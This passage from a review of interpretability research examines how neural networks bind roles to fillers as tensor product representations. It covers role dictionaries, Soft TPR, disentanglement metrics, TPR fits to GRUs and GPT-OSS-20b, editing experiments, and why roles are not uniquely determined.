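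In *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*, Park, Kim and Lee (2024) instead propose a role dictionary, along with separate dictionaries for other components. The layer compares the input with 64 learned entries, selects the eight closest, and averages them, weighted by closeness. It then adds a vector computed from the input without the dictionary. Roles and unbinding vectors share a dictionary, so the layer should select similar entries for a word when the network stores a pair and when it looks the pair up.

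The dictionary layer raised accuracy on the memory task from 44.9% to 99.3%. Park, Choi and Lee had reported high accuracy for their attention module at every level of difficulty, but in the later comparison it was less accurate than the dictionary layer on the hardest version.

The table below gives results on three other tasks. In the story task, the test swaps names such as Daniel and Bill between kinds of story, so each name appears in a setting where the network never saw it in training. The picture questions concern one, two or three objects, and the base network is a Linear Transformer, whose keys, values and queries work like roles, fillers and unbinding vectors. The last row gives perplexity, which measures how well a network predicts Wikipedia text, and lower is better. For the dictionary layer, the table shows the strongest setting from the main results.

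| Task | Original network | Attention module | Dictionary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story errors, Schlag and Schmidhuber's network, familiar names | 0.79% | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| Same network, swapped names | 8.74% | 5.61% | 3.50% |
| Story errors, Fast Weight Memory, familiar names | 0.79% | 0.45% | 0.75% |
| Same network, swapped names | 2.85% | 1.21% | 1.96% |
| Picture questions, one object (accuracy) | 69.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
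| Picture questions, two objects | 75.5% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Picture questions, three objects | 56.4% | 63.7% | 68.8% |
| Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 37.5 | 37.2 | 37.0 |

The results on swapped names are the best evidence here that poor decomposition was the problem. Both remedies help far more on swapped names than on familiar ones, and a Fast Weight Memory with more parameters than either still made 2.16% errors. The results on picture questions are less convincing. When Park and colleagues gave the Linear Transformer eight smaller heads instead of four, it scored 78.3% and 60.0% on questions about two and three objects without the module, and adding the module changed these scores by a point or less. In the dictionary study, an ordinary Transformer with no explicit roles scored 97.4%, 84.3% and 62.7% on the three kinds of question, beating the dictionary layer on questions about two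 objects.

Better decomposition also didn't make the roles easier to name. The dictionary layer has to distinguish 500 role words in the memory task, but a version with only four entries, two active at a time, scored 94.5%. Four entries are too few to serve as a vocabulary of 500 symbols, so the distinctions must lie in the weights and in the vector that bypasses the dictionary. A version with no dictionary scored 89.0%, so about four-fifths of the gain came from the surrounding ordinary layers.

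Park and colleagues write that such networks are reliably interpretable only when the conditions on roles and unbinding vectors hold. That seems right, because a role's label would be misleading if unbinding the role returned a blend of fillers. But a network can satisfy the conditions with roles that have no recognisable meaning. In the story task, the question's unbinding vector matches the role the network produces at the full stop of a relevant sentence, and these roles are similar for sentences about the same person. An analyst who used Palangi and colleagues' method of listing the words assigned to a role would find full stops and might label the role "punctuation".

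### Images with roles fixed in advance

Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the roles beforehand. They used computer-generated or staged pictures that vary in known ways. In a picture of a room, the roles are factors such as floor colour, wall colour and object shape, and the fillers are values such as magenta, orange and oblong.

An encoder turns the picture into a vector z that only has to lie close to an exact TPR, so the researchers call it a Soft TPR. They argue that real data often doesn't divide neatly into role-filler pairs, as with an idiom whose meaning doesn't come from its words. To find the nearby exact TPR, the network unbinds each of ten roles from z, replaces each result with the closest entry in a learned dictionary of fillers, and binds these entries back to the roles. A decoder then reconstructs the picture from this exact TPR.

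As in the tree machine, the network's roles are fixed, mutually orthogonal vectors, so the exact TPR has no crosstalk. Here the vectors are chosen at random, and training determines only what the network puts into each role.

The researchers use weak supervision to assign a factor to each role. They train the network on pairs of pictures that differ in one factor, and give it the number of the role for that factor but not the factor's values. A penalty encourages that role's filler to change more than any other between the two pictures. For example, if the number given is 3 whenever only the wall colour changes, role 3 comes to represent wall colour. Some such help is necessary because, by a theorem discussed later, data alone can't identify the right factors without further assumptions.

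On the hardest of three datasets, which has seven factors, Soft TPR scored 0.828 on DCI, a standard measure of disentanglement (explained below) where 1 is perfect. The next best network, which had no supervision, scored 0.475, and the best competitor with comparable supervision scored 0.355. On a dataset of cars, Soft TPR scored 0.863 against 0.664. On the third, Shapes3D, a competing network scored higher, at 0.963 against 0.926, although Sun and colleagues say that Soft TPR beats the alternatives on all datasets.

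Forcing z to match an exact TPR more closely reduced the score on the hardest dataset from 0.828 to 0.598. The looser form may be easier to learn, but it leaves a gap between what the network computes and what an analyst can read as roles and fillers. Sun and colleagues measured this gap by training small networks to predict the factors from only 100 examples. On the car dataset, the R² (where 1 is perfect) was 0.64 for predictions from z and 0.36 for predictions from the exact TPR.

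Replacing each filler with the nearest dictionary entry could erase small differences in angle, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that the readable version lacks useful information, or at least lacks it in a form that a small network can extract.

### What the scores measure

Roles can score high on any of the usual measures of separation even if nobody can say what they represent. The simplest measure, *orthogonality*, is computed from the inner products between role vectors, without labels, and measures the risk of crosstalk. For example, Soft TPR's roles are perfectly orthogonal before training starts, when they don't represent anything.

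*DCI* stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and it requires a list of the true factors for each input. The researcher trains classifiers to predict the factors from the representation and records how much each part of the representation contributes to each prediction. The disentanglement of part i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the share of part i's importance that goes to factor j, and the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. If there are two factors and a part matters for only one of them, it scores 1. A part that matters equally for both scores 0, and one with a 90–10 split scores 0.53. Completeness uses the same formula the other way round, to measure whether each factor depends on a single part. Informativeness is how accurately the classifiers predict the factors.

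On the memory task, the attention module scored about 0.97 for disentanglement, 0.67 for completeness and 0.99 for informativeness. An interpretable solution could easily have a completeness score this low, because the network has two roles by design. If the network spread x evenly over its two role vectors and kept y entirely in the filler, completeness would be about 0.37 for x and 1 for y, for an average of 0.68.

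Park and colleagues report that the original Fast Weight Memory also had a good disentanglement score, even though its roles overlapped and it failed the task. A classifier can use any pattern in a vector, but unbinding works only if the role and the unbinding vector match.

DCI also treated the whole role vector as one part, so a high score showed that roles depended on x and not on y, but not what any particular role meant. In a language network, the role vector could contain only syntax and get a perfect score even if none of its 50 dictionary entries had a recognisable label.

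To compute the *FactorVAE score*, which Kim and Mnih introduced in 2018, researchers hold one factor constant, vary the others, and find the part of the representation that changes least. A vote then assigns each part to a factor, and the score is the accuracy of those assignments. Sun and colleagues report 0.949 for Soft TPR on the hardest dataset, compared with 0.689 for the next best network. Here too the names come from the researchers' list. Without it, an analyst might see that one filler stays constant across a group of pictures but not know what the pictures have in common. The list is complete for generated pictures, unlike any list of roles for English.

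### Testing with known concepts

Recent work on ordinary networks gives two further reasons for caution. One is that an analyst can impose a clean division into roles and fillers on a representation that has none. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a Transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors. They trained a probe with the form of a TPR, using the 64 squares as roles and three states (empty, own piece and opponent's piece) as fillers. It was 99% accurate, with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes.

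They then trained the same kind of probe on artificial vectors. They drew a random vector for every combination of square and state and represented a board as the sum of its 64 vectors. The vectors for two states of the same square were unrelated, as in the crude solution to the binding problem. The TPR probe was again 99% accurate.

With only 192 combinations and 512 numbers per vector, random vectors would almost certainly be linearly independent. A linear map could then send each one to any matrix, including the outer product of a square vector and a state vector. In that case, the probe would create the separation between roles and fillers.

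The probe's square vectors provide better evidence about the Othello network itself. Roughly 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares on the board, far more than with the random vectors. The row and column distance between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, against 24% with the random vectors. Lee and colleagues nevertheless do not claim that the network represents the board as a TPR. They add that an analyst has to know in advance what structure to look for, which is easy for a board game and hard for a learned role dictionary.

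The other reason for caution is that a part can track a single concept and still affect several. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) generated sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and applied linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's vector as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Several kinds of autoencoder scored high on disentanglement and informativeness but low on completeness. Most features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

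Mueller and colleagues also made some concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together in the training data. The linear probes got worse once the correlation exceeded about 0.5, but one type of autoencoder stayed stable. It learns from the differences between paired inputs in which some concepts change, much as Soft TPR learns from pairs of pictures. Explicit-binding networks also face correlated concepts in ordinary text, where content and structure are correlated. "He", for example, is nearly always a subject. Without further assumptions, no method can separate two properties that always occur together.

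Finally, the researchers changed the strongest feature for one concept and measured the effect on all four. Changing one feature often affected several concepts, even though the effects of different features hardly interacted. A high disentanglement score therefore didn't predict whether an analyst could change one concept without affecting the others.

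## Whether changing a role changes behaviour as its label predicts

A role that correlates with subjects may represent something else that subjects share, such as coming early in the sentence, as in the hypothetical "Who is chasing?" network. Changing only the role and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as the label predicts can distinguish these possibilities, because the word, its position and its filler stay the same.

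A label is also unlikely to pass this test by chance. A role can reach a purity of 50% by chance if half of all words belong to the category. But there are about 309 million possible lists of six letters, so if an edit makes a network write exactly the list that the analyst predicted, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

None of the studies of explicit-binding networks described so far replaced one learned role with another and checked whether the output changed as the labels predicted. Researchers have made such edits in ordinary networks, which have no built-in binding or designated role vectors, so they first had to infer the roles by fitting a TPR to the networks' internal vectors.

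### Fitting a TPR and substituting it back

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method under the name Tensor Product Decomposition Network. It suits a network with two halves, an encoder that compresses the input into one vector and a decoder that writes the output from that vector. Their first networks read a sequence of digits such as 5, 2, 4 and wrote it out again. The method has four steps:

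1. Choose a role scheme and use it to split every input into filler-role pairs. With left-to-right roles, 5, 2, 4 becomes 5 in first place, 2 in second and 4 in third.
2. Give each filler and each role a vector, build the TPR from them, and pass it through a linear map that gives it the same length as the encoder's vector.
3. Adjust the fillers, the roles and the map until the result comes as close as possible to the encoder's vector over thousands of inputs. The network itself doesn't change.
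4. On new inputs, give the decoder the fitted TPR in place of the encoder's vector, without any further training, and count how often the output is right.

The last step gives the substitution accuracy. The linear map is needed because a network could store a valid TPR in stretched or rotated form, much as a height in feet carries the same information as one in metres.

The fit may fail, because a TPR must satisfy exact equations that an arbitrary encoder need not satisfy. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the encoding of QMZ minus that of QS plus that of VS must equal the encoding of VMZ, since the terms for Q and S cancel.

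On the digit task, a recurrent network that read from left to right reached a substitution accuracy above 99% with the best role scheme. None of the schemes the researchers tried worked well for a second network, which combined a left-to-right and a right-to-left reader. This network was also worse at the task, copying only 83% of sequences correctly, so it may not have learned any reliable way to store order.

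McCoy and colleagues (2026) call the method DISCOVER and apply it to four kinds of network that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. The best role scheme gave an average substitution accuracy of 97.3% in the hardest of the twelve combinations of network and task, and above 99% in the rest.

### Learning the roles of an ordinary network

The method as described needs someone to guess the role scheme. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with ROLE, a network that learns its own roles.

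The test used SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. A short set of rules determines every translation. For example, "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. "Jump and walk" means jumping first, while "jump after walk" means walking first. The network was a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. It compressed each command into 100 numbers and translated 98.47% of the test commands without a mistake.

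ROLE uses an LSTM to give each word in the same command a set of weights over a dictionary of 50 role vectors. One penalty, based on an idea from Palangi and colleagues, pushes these weights towards one-hot, and another discourages two words in a command from sharing a role. Each word has one filler vector wherever it appears, so the fillers cannot encode position. ROLE builds a TPR from the role and filler vectors and passes it through a linear map. It is trained only to match the GRU's 100 numbers, without using the actions.

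ROLE is an explicit-binding network with a role dictionary, like the question-answering and summarisation networks, but it imitates a GRU that was not designed to bind roles to fillers. The penalties make ROLE's choices discrete, and the experiment tests whether the GRU's encodings can be described in terms of discrete roles.

ROLE's learned roles largely preserve the GRU's behaviour. When ROLE's encoding replaced the GRU's, the decoder still produced the right actions for 94.83% of commands, compared with 44.00% for the best role scheme that the researchers wrote by hand. These learned roles blend several dictionary entries. Assigning each word only its highest-weighted entry lowered accuracy to 81.71%, with large differences between runs, but fitting a new TPR to those assignments raised it to 92.44%. Treating the roles as discrete symbols therefore lowers accuracy by about two points,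 provided that the other vectors can adjust.

### What the learned roles stand for

Soulos and colleagues then wrote 47 conditions by hand that predict which role ROLE gives each word, such as "the last word before 'after' gets role 8". They based these only on training commands. The conditions correctly predict every word's role in 98.7% of all commands, and are as accurate on the test commands as on the training commands. The commands contain 151,688 words, so the 47 conditions compress the role assignments considerably. ROLE uses only 16 of its 50 roles.

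In "jump around left after walk thrice", the rule assigns role 11 to "jump", 36 to "around", 8 to "left", 17 to "after", 4 to "walk" and 46 to "thrice", and ROLE assigns the same roles.

This is a much fuller account than the lists of words in the question-answering study, because it covers every role in use and the researchers checked it on commands they hadn't used to write it. Yet it yields names for few of the roles. Role 30 is easy to name because it is assigned only to the word "and". Role 46 is assigned to the last word of a command that contains "after", to the first word of one half of a command that contains "and", and to the action word of a simple command without "twice" or "thrice". An analyst who listed the words assigned to role 46 would find both "thrice" and "jump" and might conclude that the role was meaningless. Soulos and colleagues describe each line of their rule as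 readable but the whole rule as not intuitively transparent.

Role 17 occurs in every command with "after" and in no others, so a decoder that detected it could tell that the second half of the command is carried out first. But a rule that predicts which roles ROLE assigns can't establish that the decoder uses role 17 this way.

### Editing one binding at a time

An analyst can change one part of a fitted TPR with a subtraction and an addition, which Soulos and colleagues call *constituent surgery*. In the example from the first section, with subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, 2), "cats chase dogs" has rows (4, 7) and (3, 4). To make dogs the subject as well, the analyst subtracts cats ⊗ subject, with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and adds dogs ⊗ subject, with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). The result has rows (6, 9) and (2, 3), and unbinding the subject from it gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. All four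 numbers have changed, so no single number represented the subject.

The same arithmetic can change roles instead of words. Subtracting both bindings and adding them back with the roles exchanged gives rows (4, 5) and (3, 5), which represent "dogs chase cats". In a real network, the analyst starts from the network's own vector and uses the fit only to calculate the difference.

In the SCAN experiment, Soulos and colleagues subtracted "opposite" from the GRU's encoding of "jump opposite left" and added "around", which should make the decoder alternate between turning left and jumping. They also made several replacements in a row. In one example, five replacements changed the encoding of "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" into one for "look right thrice after walk around right thrice". The decoder produced the correct actions after each replacement, and accuracy stayed high across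 many such chains.

These edits show that the GRU's decoder treats its encoding as a sum of separable parts, but they are weaker evidence for what any role means. The researchers replaced words only with words of the same grammatical type, and they changed a role only when their rule required it for the new word. They never exchanged "and" for "after", because that would have changed the roles of many other words in the command. That edit would have directly tested the claim that roles 30 and 17 indicate which half of the command comes first, since changing "jump and walk" to "jump after walk" should reverse the two actions.

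### Full stops in seven language models

Large language models compute a vector for every token in every layer, rather than compressing a sentence into one vector. McCoy and colleagues guessed in 2026 that the vector for a full stop summarises the sentence before it, since that is the earliest point at which the model has processed all the words. For seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. They then replaced the vector with a fitted TPR.

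The decoder sometimes worked better on the fitted TPRs than on the model's own vectors. With varied sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it recovered 96% of sentences word for word from the TPRs and 71% from the vectors they imitated. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model stores an imperfect copy of a symbolic structure and that the fit cleans it up. They point out that the decoder was trained only on the model's vectors, so it must have learned to rely on that structure.

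Part of the gain may arise because the fitted TPR is built from the actual words of the sentence, not from the model's vector, so it can supply words that the vector represents only faintly. The researchers note that a fit can contain more information than the network it describes. Substitution accuracy can therefore overstate how neatly a network stores its input. Edits that start from the network's own vector are less exposed to this problem. On simple sentences and lists of five words, replacing one noun in the full stop's vector worked nearly as often as the decoder did without any edit.

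The full stops are also evidence against grammatical roles. Roles based on a word's place in the sentence's parse tree gave a clearly worse fit than roles based on its distance from both ends of the sentence, even after the researchers trained new decoders to write out the parse tree instead of the sentence. The decoders seem to have derived any grammar they needed from word order.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

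A newly trained decoder gives little evidence of how the language model uses its vectors, so McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS produce the answers in their main experiment. The tasks were short sums, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of small Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The model was right at least 94% of the time on every task except the syllogisms, where it was right 76% of the time.

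They fitted a TPR to each of the model's 25 layers, under the hypothesis that each word's vector contains that word and all the words before it. The role of an earlier word has two parts, its own position and the position of the word whose vector contains it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" has the role "subject adjective, as seen from the subject noun" in the vector for "poet", and "subject adjective, as seen from the object noun" in the vector for "spy". The roles differ because "tall" should affect the poet and not the spy.

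The researchers wrote a program for each task to assign these positions. They then replaced the model's vectors for the whole input, in every layer, except those for the fixed text of the prompt. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 points, with the largest drop on arithmetic. Fits that used only each vector's own word did worse, as did fits that used word order without the task's structure. The work took a little over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, for one model and six narrow tasks.

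### Moving a word to another role

The edits to GPT-OSS come closest in this literature to directly testing a role's label. To move "clever" from the object to the subject of "The spy helped the clever poet", McCoy and colleagues subtract "clever" bound to "object adjective" and add "clever" bound to "subject adjective". Each vector also contains the earlier words, so the vectors for "spy" and "helped", which now come after "clever", need a trace of it too. The researchers therefore edit every vector that the fit predicts should differ, across words and layers. In the passive task, GPT-OSS should then write "The poet was helped by the clever spy".

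Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. The main results include these success rates:

| Edit | Kind | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum | Filler | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | Filler | 99% |
| Change how often a program repeats a list | Filler | 100% |
| Change which function a program calls | Filler | 95% |
| Change which variable the function receives | Filler | 96% |
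| Swap two numbers in a sum | Role | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | Role | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to the other noun | Role | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the doctor" | Role | 89.2% |
| Move a clause such as "who helped the doctor" | Role | 95.8% |

These rows are better than average. If each is one of the 31 types and all types count equally, the other 21 average about 87%. Some of the shortfall may also come from GPT-OSS's mistakes, since it gets a quarter of the syllogisms wrong without any edit.

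Editing a role can require changes elsewhere in the answer. In the present-tense task, when a clause moves from a plural noun to a singular one, its verb must change from "help" to "helps". An edit that only moved words, without changing which noun the clause modifies in the model's representation, would leave the verb in the wrong form.

McCoy and colleagues considered two simpler explanations for why the edits worked. The edits might only adjust a built-in marker for word position, which many Transformers add to each word's vector. GPT-OSS has no such marker because it handles position inside its attention mechanism. Alternatively, "subject adjective" might really mean something like "second word". To test this, they compared edits that respected sentence structure with edits that respected only linear order, and only the structural edits succeeded often.

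When the researchers edited only the vectors of the target words, edits to fillers worked almost as well as before, but edits to roles worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and to spread information about its position across the vectors of other words. Editing only a vector that perfectly predicted "subject" might therefore have little effect, even though the label was right.

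### Pairs left out of the fit

A TPR can fit a network well even if the network has no separate roles, as the random Othello vectors showed. For example, if a network stored cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as unrelated vectors, a flexible enough TPR could reproduce them, and edits that swap one stored pair for another would also work.

McCoy and colleagues addressed this by withholding some pairs from the fit. For example, they fitted a TPR to lists that never had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If the network stored C-in-third-place as an isolated item, the fitted TPR could not predict its vector. If the network combined a vector for C with a vector for third place, the TPR could predict the combination from what it had learned on other lists. They confirmed this reasoning on networks they had built by hand, some with systematic binding and some without.

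The baseline is a form of guessing that is hard to beat, because it assumes the fit places every letter outside the withheld pairs correctly. If a list contains three withheld pairs, the three remaining letters can fill the three empty places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so guessing succeeds 17% of the time. With four withheld pairs, it succeeds 4% of the time.

When more pairs were withheld, the fits to most of the small networks beat this baseline comfortably, as did the fits to full stops in all seven language models and to GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks. The fits to Transformers that interleaved letters didn't clearly beat guessing. Neither did the fit to GPT-OSS on arithmetic, even though swapping two numbers in a sum had worked 97.8% of the time. So for arithmetic there is good evidence that edits work, but evidence that the model combines separate numbers and positions is missing.

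The experiment withheld the pairs only from the fit. The language models' training data had included all the words in all sorts of positions, so the experiment doesn't show that the models can handle combinations absent from that data.

### What copying a vector from one prompt to another shows

Zhang and McCoy approach the same question through *activation patching*, a common editing technique. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. One of their prompts is "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". The other replaces "actor" with "linguist". Copying the right vector from the second run into the first makes the model answer "linguist" to the first prompt.

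If the vectors are TPRs, the copied vector and the original differ only in the subject's filler, by

W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

where W is the linear map from the fit. Zhang and McCoy computed this difference and used it to build the patch, which meant they didn't have to run the second prompt. They tried both kinds of patch at every layer and at 14 token positions in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20b. In each model, the effects of the computed patches and the copied ones had a correlation of 0.9998 or higher.

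The agreement is striking, but it is weak evidence about roles because all these edits keep the role fixed and change the filler. A model that stored actor-as-subject and linguist-as-subject as unrelated vectors would show the same difference between the two prompts, and a fit could learn that difference. Zhang and McCoy also report an exploratory experiment in which their fits generalised to withheld pairs, which is more direct evidence about whether roles are separate.

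The fitted TPRs also left much of the language models' vectors unexplained. They accounted for over 90% of the variation in vectors from models built to represent sentences, but the lower bound for the three general language models was only 60%. On small recurrent networks, fits that captured about 94% of the variation kept 99.97% of the answers right, so the unexplained part may matter only for some tasks. Ruling out hidden content in a model, for example, would require examining the part of the vector that the roles and fillers leave out.

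### Networks that a bag of words describes

Some networks don't seem to bind words to roles in any consistent way. In their 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues also analysed four networks trained to turn ordinary sentences into vectors. They trained classifiers on these vectors and counted how often a classifier gave the same answer when they replaced a vector with its fitted TPR. For comparison, they fitted a "bag of words", which gives every word the same role and so discards word order.

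On three of the four classification tasks, the bag of words did about as well as any real role scheme. For SPINN, a network that combines words along a parse tree, the classifiers agreed with the original 74% of the time with a bag of words and 76% with tree positions. On the fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, tree positions raised agreement from 58% to 76% for SPINN and from 49% to 67% for a sentiment network that also uses parse trees. For Skip-thought, which learned by predicting neighbouring sentences, no scheme exceeded 37%. The researchers conjectured that these networks store a bag of words plus incomplete structural information.

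A better search for roles didn't change the overall findings much. Soulos and colleagues used ROLE to learn a role scheme for the same four networks. Compared with the bag of words, ROLE's error was about 7% lower for InferSent, which was trained on sentence inference, 21% lower for SPINN and 41% lower for the sentiment network, but slightly higher for Skip-thought. They concluded that ROLE gave no evidence of compositional structure in these networks, though the result for the sentiment network looks like evidence of some structure. That network receives a parse tree as part of its input, so it has less structure to learn.

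These models date from 2013 to 2017, and the later results for full stops suggest that today's language models keep much more order. Training may explain the difference. In the 2026 experiments, small networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on the letters' original order, also matched a bag of words reasonably well. Binding seems to appear when the task requires it, so an analyst can't assume that a network has it just because its input has structure.

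Binding in the vectors also doesn't guarantee that a network will handle new combinations of roles and fillers. Earlier studies found that networks often fail on known words in new positions, such as "hedgehog" as an object when they have seen it only as a subject. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may happen because training shapes clean role-filler vectors for the combinations in the data and leaves the others untouched. An analyst would then find clean roles wherever there was data to check them on, but those roles would stop working on unfamiliar inputs.

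McCoy and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A simple program could solve all their tasks, which isn't true of most uses of language. They chose the roles themselves, based on their knowledge of the task, and they don't claim to know how the model produces these vectors. They also interpret the 90.3% success rate as a sign that GPT-OSS processes its internal symbols only approximately as a symbol system would.

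### The missing edit in explicit-binding networks

An explicit-binding network would be easier to test than GPT-OSS because the role vector has a known location. The analyst could replace it without fitting it first, and leave the filler unchanged. For example, in (12/3)/(8/4), which equals 2, the mathematics network of Schlag and colleagues gives the 4 a role from the cluster labelled "numerator". If the label is right, replacing that role with one from the "denominator" cluster should make the network treat the expression as 12 divided by 3 × 8 × 4, and output 1/8.

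If the network still answered 2, that would mean either that the role does not do what its label suggests or that other heads carry the same information. Two controls would help interpret the result. Replacing the role with another from the same cluster should have no effect, and replacing it with a random vector of the same length would show how much any replacement disrupts the network.

The experiment would be harder to interpret in the summarisation network of Jiang and colleagues. That network computes the role from the filler, so a swapped role would be paired with a filler it never accompanies in normal use. Replacing a role could also have no visible effect, because the decoder could still recover the grammar from the filler. In GPT-OSS, the structural information lay in the vectors of words other than the one being moved, and a network with built-in roles could also store structure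 outside them.

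## Whether there is one correct set of roles

Swapping a role and checking whether the network's output changes as the role's label predicts is a hard test of that label, but a different set of roles, with different labels, might predict the same change. Two analysts could then describe one network in conflicting terms and both be right about its behaviour, and neither could claim that their roles were the only correct set.

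### One matrix, many factorisations

Put the filler vectors of a structure side by side as the columns of a matrix F, and the role vectors as the columns of a matrix R. The TPR is then T = FRᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For any invertible matrix A of the right size,

FRᵀ = (FA)(RA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

because the right-hand side equals F A A⁻¹ Rᵀ, and A cancels against its inverse. The columns of FA are new fillers, the columns of RA⁻ᵀ are new roles, and their bindings add up to exactly the same T. There are infinitely many invertible matrices, so T has infinitely many such descriptions.

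The smallest example is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. One TPR that produces it binds the filler (1, 0) to the role (1, 0) and the filler (0, 1) to the role (0, 1). Another binds (1, 1)/√2 to itself and (1, −1)/√2 to itself. The first binding gives a matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), the second gives one with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and the two matrices add up to the identity. In both TPRs the roles have length one and are at right angles, so unbinding is exact and both would get a perfect orthogonality score.

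With the simplest roles from the first section, subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the matrix T for "cats chase dogs" has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Binding cats to (1, −1) and the vector (4, 3) to (0, 1) gives the same matrix. An analyst would reject this second description because (4, 3) is cats plus dogs and no word has that vector. But rejecting it for that reason requires knowing the vocabulary, which T doesn't contain.

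An explicit-binding network computes its own fillers and roles, so nobody has to recover them from T. But if the later layers receive only the sum, a network that computed the alternative pairs would behave identically from that point on. Some designs allow fewer alternatives than others. In the question-answering network of Palangi and colleagues, each matrix holds one word's binding, which is a single outer product and so has only one factorisation apart from scale. The mathematics network of Schlag and colleagues multiplies fillers and roles number by number, so doubling the first number of every filler and halving the first number of every role leaves every product unchanged. This rescaling does change the distances between role vectors, which Schlag and colleagues used to form their clusters, so two networks with identical answers could produce different clusters.

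### What pins the roles down

Almost any set of roles fits a single matrix, but a network encodes thousands of structures, and if its fillers represent content, "cats" should have the same vector in all of them. If the vocabulary also includes foxes = (2, −1), binding cats to (1, 1) and foxes to (0, 1) gives rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), which is the matrix for "cats chase dogs". An analyst who had only this matrix and the list of word vectors could conclude that the sentence is about cats and foxes.

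The sentence "Dogs chase cats" rules this out. Its matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), which the roles (1, 1) and (0, 1) can produce only with the fillers (3, 1) and (−2, 1). The vector (3, 1) represents "dogs", but (−2, 1) doesn't represent any word. Each additional sentence rules out more rival roles in the same way.

Even when the role vector of every word is determined, the entries of a role dictionary may not be. Take a dictionary with entries a = (1, 1)/√2 and b = (1, −1)/√2. The subject role is 0.71a + 0.71b and the object role is 0.71a − 0.71b, so this dictionary reproduces every sentence that the original one does. It fails only if each word must select exactly one entry, because no noun has the role a or b alone.

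How much this helps in practice depends on how close the selection is to one-hot. In Palangi and colleagues' network the weights can't be negative, which excludes −0.71. But training only slightly penalises an even blend of two entries, so the network could still represent subjects as such a blend and objects as one of those entries alone. Jiang and colleagues' summarisation network has less freedom to do this because its selections are nearly discrete.

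Even a shared vocabulary, one-hot selection and many varied sentences don't fully determine the roles and fillers. An analyst can still renumber the entries, or double every filler and halve every role. If verbs only ever fill the verb role, the analyst can rescale the verbs and that role separately from the nouns. If every sentence fills the same roles, the analyst can also add a constant vector to every filler. For instance, adding (1, 0) to both nouns adds 1 to each number in the top row of every sentence's matrix, which a fixed bias can subtract. None of these changes affects which words share a role, so a label such as "subject" still fits.

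When only one word ever fills a role, the data do not distinguish that word bound to the role from a single unanalysed vector. In the SCAN experiment, for example, ROLE assigned role 30 only to "and".

Fits to ordinary networks leave more undetermined because they pass the TPR through a linear map. Replacing each row (x, y) of a matrix with (x + y, x + 2y) turns the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1) and (1, 2). A linear map can make or undo this change, so both pairs fit equally well, and the data don't determine whether the subject and object roles are at right angles. McCoy and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that the major alternatives to the outer product are all special cases of a linearly transformed TPR, so a successful fit doesn't identify which binding method the network uses.

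### Assumptions that data can't replace

The same difficulty arises whenever a network has to separate the factors behind its data without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version for data generated from several independent factors, such as a picture generated from an object's size and brightness. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one part of it. According to the theorem, two or more independent factors can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the new set has the same probability distribution as the old.

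For example, if x and y are independent standard normal variables, so are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, the same combinations as in the alternative description of the identity matrix. A process could draw the new pair, convert it back to x and y, and generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method given only the pictures can't determine which pair generated them, and a representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. The theorem also covers uniform distributions, for which a simple rotation wouldn't work.

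Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. They argue that assumptions are necessary both about the model, so that it prefers certain solutions, and about the data, so that those solutions match the process that generated it. For a role dictionary, one-hot selection is an assumption about the model. That English sentences divide into 20 or 50 discrete roles is an assumption about the data, and a network can make clean selections even if it is false.

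In some settings the extra assumptions are known to be enough. Independent component analysis can recover separate signals from a mixture when the mixing is linear and the signals are independent and not normally distributed, but Locatello and colleagues note that comparable guarantees are generally unavailable when the mixing is non-linear. Another approach uses known relations between examples, such as the pairs of pictures used to train Sun and colleagues' Soft TPR.

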